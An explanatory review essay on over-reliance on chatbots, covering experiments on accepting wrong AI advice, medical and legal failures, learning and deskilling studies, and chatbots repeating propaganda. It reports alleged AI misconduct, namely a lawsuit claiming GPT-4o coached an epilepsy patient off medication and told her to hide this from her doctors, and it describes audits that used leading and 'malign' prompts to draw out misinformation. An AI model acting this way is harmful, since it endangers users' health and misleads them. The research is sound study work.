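error rate × share of errors a check catches × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 90% of errors, and a missed error costs her an hour. (These numbers are invented.) Checking then pays if the chatbot is wrong more than about 9% of the time. Over 100 answers, three chatbots would compare as follows:

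| | Wrong 20% of the time | Wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does she check? | Yes | No | No |
| Errors she misses | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Minutes spent checking | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Minutes lost to missed errors | 120 | 300 | 60 |

The second chatbot makes a quarter as many errors as the first, but she misses more errors with it because she has stopped checking. The same would be true of any chatbot that is wrong between 2% and 9% of the time. She is still right to stop checking, because she loses 300 minutes with the second chatbot and 620 with the first.

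She can still make the wrong decision. She has to guess the error rate, and she can learn little about it from the chatbot's confident tone. If someone else, such as a client or a patient, would lose the hour because of a missed error, she may check too little even if her guess is right.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking. Their three main experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

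In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

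The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation helps. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The share of correct answers in the two experiments was:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory, no reward | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
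| Online, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

(The columns for the chatbot include puzzles on which people chose not to consult it.)

The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, because access to a chatbot and the timing of its wrong answers were assigned at random. The finding that people followed 80% of the wrong answers is harder to interpret. More than half of the answers people gave without a chatbot were also wrong, and GPT-4o was recommending the wrong answer that already tempts people. Some participants may have thought about the puzzle, settled on 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it. Shaw and Nave would count that as surrender, because they inferred how participants had thought from their answers alone.

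Following the chatbot was reasonable on average, because it was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone. If we average the results for right and wrong advice, people got about 51% of the puzzles right with the chatbot and 46% without it.

Reward and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 20% to 42%. But they improved people's unaided answers even more, so wrong advice now lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points instead of 12, and on average the chatbot no longer helped. The comparison is approximate because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and people outside a laboratory seldom learn immediately that an answer was wrong.

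In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave tried a 30-second time limit. It made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but did not clearly make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, which gave them less reason to check its answers. In the laboratory, those who had it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, although about half of its advice was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

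Expertise helps people reject a chatbot's wrong answers, but not always. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then again after seeing an LLM's answer with links to its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

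When the LLM was wrong, physicians who had been right were more likely to abandon their answer if one of its sources seemed to support it. They kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the LLM. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the misleading ones may have come with harder questions. Trusting citations was also reasonable in general, since the LLM was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source. But a physician who glances at a citation and sees the expected words may mistakenly feel that they have checked the answer.

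### How people lose good medical advice

A puzzle comes with all the information needed to solve it, but a person asking a chatbot about a headache has to decide what to tell it and may leave out the detail that matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each scenario, they had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

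When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without an LLM chose the right action about as often as those using one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

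Some users never gave the model all the information they had. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of these, the user added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

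Users also left out many of the models' correct suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and the user listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so users picked out the correct suggestions hardly better than chance. Dropping correct advice is a different problem from over-reliance, but someone who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones will make both mistakes.

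The participants were not ill, and a person with a real headache might describe it more carefully or might panic. The models also date from 2024. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's current models are significantly better at answering health questions. That is very likely true, but the older models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time. To help people much more, newer models would have to get better at asking questions and at making the important advice stand out.

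Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human users and 2026 models. The closest studies leave out either the users or the diagnosis:

- *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
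- In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), LLMs and junior doctors questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the LLMs in 27%, and the doctors needed fewer questions.
- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) did involve real users, of Google's health app. People who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment felt better prepared than people who used an ordinary one. The study did not test whether they understood their condition correctly.

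Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients did much better than the real people, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. The researchers could infer little or nothing about how well real people would do on a scenario from how well the simulated patients did on it.

### Invented cases in court filings

The best-documented examples of over-reliance come from lawyers, because judges describe them in their rulings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT and submitted court decisions that did not exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin lists that case and many later ones in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked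 Judges* (2025). By June 4, 2026, the count had reached 1,545, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By October 10, it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

The database grew by about five cases a day in both parts of 2026, so the rapid acceleration of 2025 seems to have ended. But like the counts of psychiatric cases, this count leaves out cases that nobody noticed or recorded, so it doesn't show how often lawyers rely on invented citations.

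It is hard to argue that these lawyers were saving time sensibly. Looking up a case might take two minutes. If an invented one takes up 40 hours of the lawyer's time in hearings and lost work, checking every citation saves time overall when more than one in 1,200 is false. The real rate can be far higher. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% even in specialised legal research tools, which search for sources before answering. Lawyers who don't check presumably either believe that the tool can't invent a case or expect nobody to notice. Invented cases also harm clients and waste the time of opponents and judges, who have to search for them.

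### Lawsuits over medical advice

Two lawsuits filed in California in 2026 blame ChatGPT's medical advice for serious physical harm. No court has tested the allegations in either. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years before she died in 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for stopping the drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they argue ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

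The other plaintiff, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says that because of this advice he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

Both plaintiffs will have to address what would have happened without the chatbot. Wan might have stopped her medication even if ChatGPT had not given her a plan, and people often wait too long to see a doctor. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was whether or not they used an LLM. The chat logs should be more informative here than in many of the suicide cases, because they can be checked for a dosing schedule. If ChatGPT did tell Wan to hide the plan, it also discouraged her from consulting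 the people most likely to notice the danger.

### Whether people trust chatbots more than other sources

People also believe false web pages and follow mistaken doctors' advice. Shaw and Nave found that people accept a chatbot's wrong answers, but they did not test how often people accept wrong answers from a website or a person. Their experiments therefore don't show that people accept a chatbot's errors more readily than errors from other sources.

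Evidence comparing chatbots with other sources is mixed. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of those 63 said they had followed the advice and 19% said they had cross-checked it, both lower than for search engines. People seemed more cautious about acting on a chatbot's advice but less inclined to verify it. The sample is small, and people may not remember what they checked. The experiment by Bean and colleagues is stronger evidence. In it, people using chatbots did no worse at deciding what to do than people using their usual sources, but they did worse at identifying the condition.

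Search results may show two websites that disagree, which warns the reader that one of them could be wrong. A chatbot usually removes that warning by combining its material into a single coherent answer. This can also be an advantage, because search results can give prominence to severe but unlikely diseases and make people anxious, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* points out.

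Relying on a source that is usually right can be rational, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Nobody has time to verify everything, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study made far fewer errors with the LLM than without it. But a low average error rate doesn't justify trusting every answer equally. Someone with epilepsy should ask a doctor before changing a dose even if the chatbot is right 99% of the time, though they could accept its film suggestion unchecked.

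Checking a chatbot's answer also requires some independent knowledge. The physicians had to write down their own answer before they saw the LLM's, which gave them something to compare it with. A user who always asks the chatbot first has no answer of their own to compare, and may over time become less able to produce one.

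## How chatbot use affects learning and skill

Asking a chatbot before trying to answer is a form of cognitive offloading, which psychologists studied long before chatbots. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less thinking, such as tilting your head to make out a rotated picture. Whether people offload depends partly on how good they think they are at the task. They can misjudge their ability and offload when they shouldn't, according to the summary in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*.

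People can do badly without an aid for different reasons. A man who has followed his phone's directions for an hour may take a wrong turn when the battery dies, although he knows the city as well as ever. A newcomer who has always followed the phone never learned the streets. A taxi driver who knew them ten years ago may have forgotten them. Only the taxi driver has lost a skill, which researchers call deskilling. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single test after taking a chatbot away. To show deskilling, they must test people before and after a long period of use and compare them with similar people who didn't use the aid.

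Offloading can prevent learning because people often learn through effort. A student working through an equation has to recall a method, choose a step, notice when it fails and try another. If a chatbot supplies the answer, she does little of this. But an hour spent hunting for a misplaced bracket teaches her hardly any algebra, and a chatbot that finds it gives her time for the next problem. We should therefore expect harm mainly when the chatbot does the part she is supposed to be learning.

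### School mathematics in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. All of the roughly fifty classes practised with textbooks and notes. The researchers assigned some classes to use a plain chatbot as well, some a tutoring chatbot, and the rest no chatbot. The school had already sorted students into these classes at random.

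Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The plain one worked much like ChatGPT. The tutoring one had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes. Adding the estimated effects to the average scores of the students without a chatbot gives these results:

| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score, no aids (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
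| No chatbot | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam drop was about five points out of 100, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly one point to ten. The tutoring chatbot more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

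The students misjudged both effects. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring chatbot thought they had done better on the exam. A teacher who sees only assisted work could also misjudge how much students have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it.

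Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", and the most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time. Its errors on a practice problem greatly lowered practice scores but had little effect on the matching exam problem. The study's estimates imply that roughly two-thirds of the exam loss would have remained even if the chatbot had made no errors, though the figure is imprecise. A newer model that gets school mathematics right would mislead fewer students, but it would also make it easier for them to get through practice without solving the problems.

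The students took the exam on the same day they practiced, so the trial shows that they learned less from those sessions. It doesn't show that they lost anything they already knew, or how far behind they would be after a year.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All regularly used the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had also urged them to work quickly.

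Engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without the assistant ran into more errors while working, and the researchers suspect that fixing them was good practice. Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

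Anthropic, which published the research, also describes six ways in which people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
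| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The pattern is weak evidence that engineers learn when they keep doing the thinking. The top score comes from two people, and everyone chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious programmers already. The difference between the two randomised groups is much better evidence, though with 52 people the true effect could be small or very large. The company sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

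The quiz came straight after the task, so it couldn't show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) followed 55 students for 48 hours. At the end, 41% of those who had used AI could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those who had worked alone. The students who worked alone had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain much of the difference. Recalling a line is also a poor test of understanding, especially if ChatGPT wrote the line.

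The average result across programming courses is less alarming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) combined ten studies of learning with 1,069 participants. When students could use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who had learned without it. When students could not use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval −0.36 to +0.24). The interval includes a loss as large as the Turkish one, about 0.2 standard deviations, and a gain of similar size. Six of the ten studies did not assign students at random.

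### What happens just after the chatbot is removed

Even a few minutes with a chatbot can affect what people do next. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 American adults for three online experiments. Some worked through fractions or reading questions with a chatbot, which the researchers then removed without warning. The others worked alone throughout. On the last three questions, which everyone had to answer alone, the results were:

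| | Solved, after using the chatbot | Solved, never had it | Skipped, after using it | Skipped, never had it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect measured in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could reach three by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the chatbot group than in the group without one. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

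These adults must still have known how to do fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot, but some had missed a little practice and others may have lost interest. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, and working alone probably felt slow after instant help. Liu and colleagues suggest that people come to expect tasks to take seconds, so unaided work feels harder and they offload more. If this happened every day, it could matter a great deal, but the researchers did not test whether the effect lasts even an hour.

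In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The comparison group, which never had a chatbot, solved 77%. People who had the chatbot but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, although they had worked alone just like the comparison group. The chatbot can hardly have caused that 12-point gap, which probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use one. Similar differences between people could explain some of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

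### Trials in which chatbots helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot can increase learning. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored about 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the scores were about 54% and 50%.

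The gain a week later narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students in the ChatGPT group were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Still, nobody broke the rules in the second session, and the essays students wrote then without AI also tended to favour the ChatGPT group. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. But many trials in this field use specially designed tutors instead of an ordinary chatbot.

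ChatGPT can also help students who don't converse with it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help with mathematics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-tutor group.

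The results from Turkey and Middlebury can be reconciled because the students were learning different things. At Middlebury they were learning facts and ideas, which a good explanation teaches directly. In Turkey they were practising how to solve problems, and students learn this less well by reading a solution than by finding one. Contractor and Reyes also offer a small mathematical model in which the same chatbot can help or harm learning. A student divides her effort between reading and writing an essay. Both teach her something, and she cares about her knowledge and the quality of the essay. If the chatbot tutors her, she learns more from each unit of reading effort. If it writes the essay instead, her own work no longer improves the essay, so she puts less effort into both reading and writing.

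With every other constant set to 1, as in one of their illustrations, and R standing for how much a unit of reading effort teaches, the model gives

knowledge if she writes the essay = 2 × (R² + 1) + 1

knowledge if the chatbot writes it = R² + 1

R is squared because better explanations make her reading more productive and also encourage her to read more. The 2 appears because she benefits from knowledge twice when she writes, once for its own sake and once because it improves the essay. Without a chatbot, R is 1 and she gains 5 units of knowledge. If the chatbot raises R to 1.5, she gains 7.5 units by writing the essay herself but only 3.25 by letting the chatbot write it. If she hands over the essay, the chatbot would have to raise R to 2 for her to learn as much as she would without it.

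The students' chat logs fit this account. Most users asked ChatGPT mainly for explanations, while 9% had it do the work. Graders rated this group's first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, graders rated the group's essays slightly below the others'. Only a handful of students were in this group, and they had chosen to use ChatGPT this way.

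### Design features that protect learning

Better evidence comes from six experiments, found by Contractor and Reyes, that randomly steered people towards one way of using the same AI tool. In four, later test scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations when the tool withheld answers, when students had to take notes, or when they received written guidance or a structured sequence of prompts. In the fifth, a tutoring design taught no more than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

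These gains are relative to ordinary use of the tool. In Turkey, students whose chatbot tutor withheld answers scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those with the plain chatbot, but only as well as those with no chatbot. The tutor also had the teachers' solutions, so the trial can't prove that its hints made the difference, though the plain chatbot's errors had only a small effect, which suggests that the hints mattered.

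Explaining one's own reasoning to the chatbot may help too. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a strategy game with AI help did no better overall in later games without it than people who had never had help. Those who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages did do better, though they may have been keener players to begin with.

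A chatbot designed to protect learning helps only if students keep using it. Anthropic points out that the major chatbots now offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but a student with homework due in ten minutes can switch to the ordinary mode. In the Turkish classrooms, staff made sure that nobody opened another website, but most students working at home have no such supervision.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines what happens without such control, using data from a commercial mathematics platform. It compares problems that chatbots can easily solve with problems they can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises the result from 3.2 million interactions over ten years: after ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems it could solve and later did worse on supervised questions. The data don't show which students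 used a chatbot, but if students had merely become lazier, they should have spent less time on all the problems.

### Brain activity and reported effort

The best-known study of chatbots and thinking is much weaker evidence than these trials. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people at universities in one area while they wrote essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had the most trouble quoting their own essays. The researchers called this pattern "cognitive debt".

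Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and former unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connections, which the researchers took as a sign of a lasting effect. But the groups were small, with nine people in each if split evenly. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the other group had already done so three times. That difference in practice alone might explain the difference in brain activity.

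In *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that the study needed about 159 participants. They criticise it for running up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how it corrected for chance findings, and for reporting opposite results in two places about which group quoted better in the final session. They add that weaker connections between brain regions could reflect shifts in attention or strategy rather than less engagement. Trouble quoting an essay is also unsurprising if ChatGPT wrote much of it. The study's website asks readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary.

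It is also easy to read too much into *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They asked 319 people who used AI at work to describe 936 tasks and say how much critical thinking each had involved. People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

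The survey measured how much effort people thought they had made, not how well they could think. People can make less effort when they use AI without becoming worse at thinking. Always relying on AI might eventually weaken their thinking, but researchers would have to test them without it to find out. Easy tasks may also explain the link between trusting AI and making less effort, because people may both trust AI more with easy work and think less hard about it.

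### Whether professionals lose skills they already have

The most striking evidence of deskilling comes from a study of colonoscopy rather than chatbots. In a colonoscopy, doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer, and Budzyń and colleagues studied hospitals that had introduced AI to spot them in the video image. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that doctors working without the AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

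If the AI caused that fall, it reduced detections in unassisted examinations by about a fifth. But nobody assigned the AI at random, and patients, staff or workloads may also have changed. Even if it weakened the doctors' skills, watching a screen for highlighted growths is quite different from asking a chatbot questions. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling among chatbot users, but we can't use it to estimate how common that deskilling is.

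The evidence on professionals who use AI to write is more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite a three-month field experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Perhaps experienced lawyers notice what is good in a draft and learn from it. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether chatbot users' skills fade over years.

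### When losing a skill matters

Many people who use calculators have forgotten how to do long division, with little harm. Lee and colleagues point out that teachers once objected to calculators, and Socrates to writing. Losing a skill can be worthwhile if the aid is reliable and nearly always available. A programmer who needs the Python library Trio for one afternoon may lose nothing by never learning it.

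The comparison with calculators works less well for children. An adult who understands algebra can safely forget long division, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions will struggle to learn algebra. A calculator also leaves the child to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can read the question, choose the method and write out the working, which may leave the child with nothing to practise.

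For professionals, the danger is in the cases the AI gets wrong. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's old observation that when machines do the routine work, people are left to handle the exceptions without the practice that would have prepared them. A more reliable machine causes fewer emergencies but also gives people less practice for them. People can check some answers they couldn't produce, for example by substituting a solution back into an equation. But in Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI users fell furthest behind in finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check the AI's work.

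Regular practice without the aid is one remedy. Bastani and colleagues note that American aviation regulators have advised pilots to use autopilot less so they can still fly without it. A hospital could likewise have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, but if the software finds growths that doctors miss, some of those patients' growths could go undetected.

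## How chatbots pass false claims to their users

A person who no longer checks a chatbot's answers relies entirely on the chatbot's sources. One source of false claims is the training text. If many pages repeat a falsehood, the model becomes more likely to repeat it too, whether or not anyone planted it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature*, which found that models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese than in English, and that the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. Tech Policy Press warns that a chatbot disguises the source of such material, so readers get a state's opinion without being told whose it is.

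A chatbot can also invent a claim that appears on no page, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Live search can introduce false claims too, because the program looks up web pages and puts them into the context, and the LLM writes its answer from them. If a page is false, even a faithful summary of it will be false. The answer can also be wrong when the pages are accurate. NPR cites research that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were not supported by the cited sources.

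A propagandist can publish pages in the hope that chatbots will pick them up, in training or through search. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, calls this "LLM grooming".

### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which few reliable pages exist. Researchers coined the term for search engines, but *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots that search the web. A search on whether the Earth is flat finds thousands of sound pages, but if someone asks whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, the only pages that mention the 13 laboratories may be the ones making the claim.

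Every invented news story starts out in a data void, meaning that no reliable source covers it, because journalists don't debunk a story before anyone has heard it. Fact-checkers fill the void when they publish a correction. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones, and that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

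Only a small share of the pages chatbots cite are unreliable, but a much larger share of conversations include at least one. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims, wording the questions both as a sceptic would and as a believer looking for confirmation would. Depending on the assistant, 0.7% to 2.3% of the cited sources with a credibility rating were unreliable, and the believer's wording made little difference. However, GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site.

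Companies can block known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions from its training text. But in *SWARM*, by Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda because such content also appears on mainstream sites.

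### How journalists rated answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how chatbots answer ordinary questions about current affairs. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*.

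The 20% figure is a better guide to how often users would read something seriously wrong, since the larger figure includes faults such as poor sourcing. Gemini also raised the average substantially, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four answered the same number of questions. Broadcasters have an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. But they also acknowledge in their report that the assistants had improved since the BBC's first study in February 2025.

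### The Pravda network

Other audits test chatbots only on claims already known to be false. The best known concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites (separate from the older site Pravda.ru) that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The organisation inferred that the network was probably meant for AI models and not for people, which is a reasonable guess, though the network's operators have not said so.

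In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. For each claim, it wrote a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots gave reasons, although Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine.

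NewsGuard concluded that the Pravda network had "infected" chatbots, but its figures don't show how often Pravda was the source. About 150 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article containing one. Some chatbots don't cite sources, so Pravda may have influenced more than 56 answers. But Pravda copies its stories from other sites, where a chatbot could have found the same claims.

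When chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, the claims probably reached them through live search rather than training data. One chatbot cited an article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, and companies take much longer than that to train and release a model.

### Why a second test found so much less

In a test published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on April 22, 2025. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, half from Manchester and half from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a falsehood.

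The most important difference is in the prompts. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", whereas two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or tried to elicit misinformation. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of its answers to neutral questions, 35% to leading ones and 60% to malign ones. (These numbers are invented.) NewsGuard's mixture would give

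(5% + 35% + 60%) / 3 ≈ 33%

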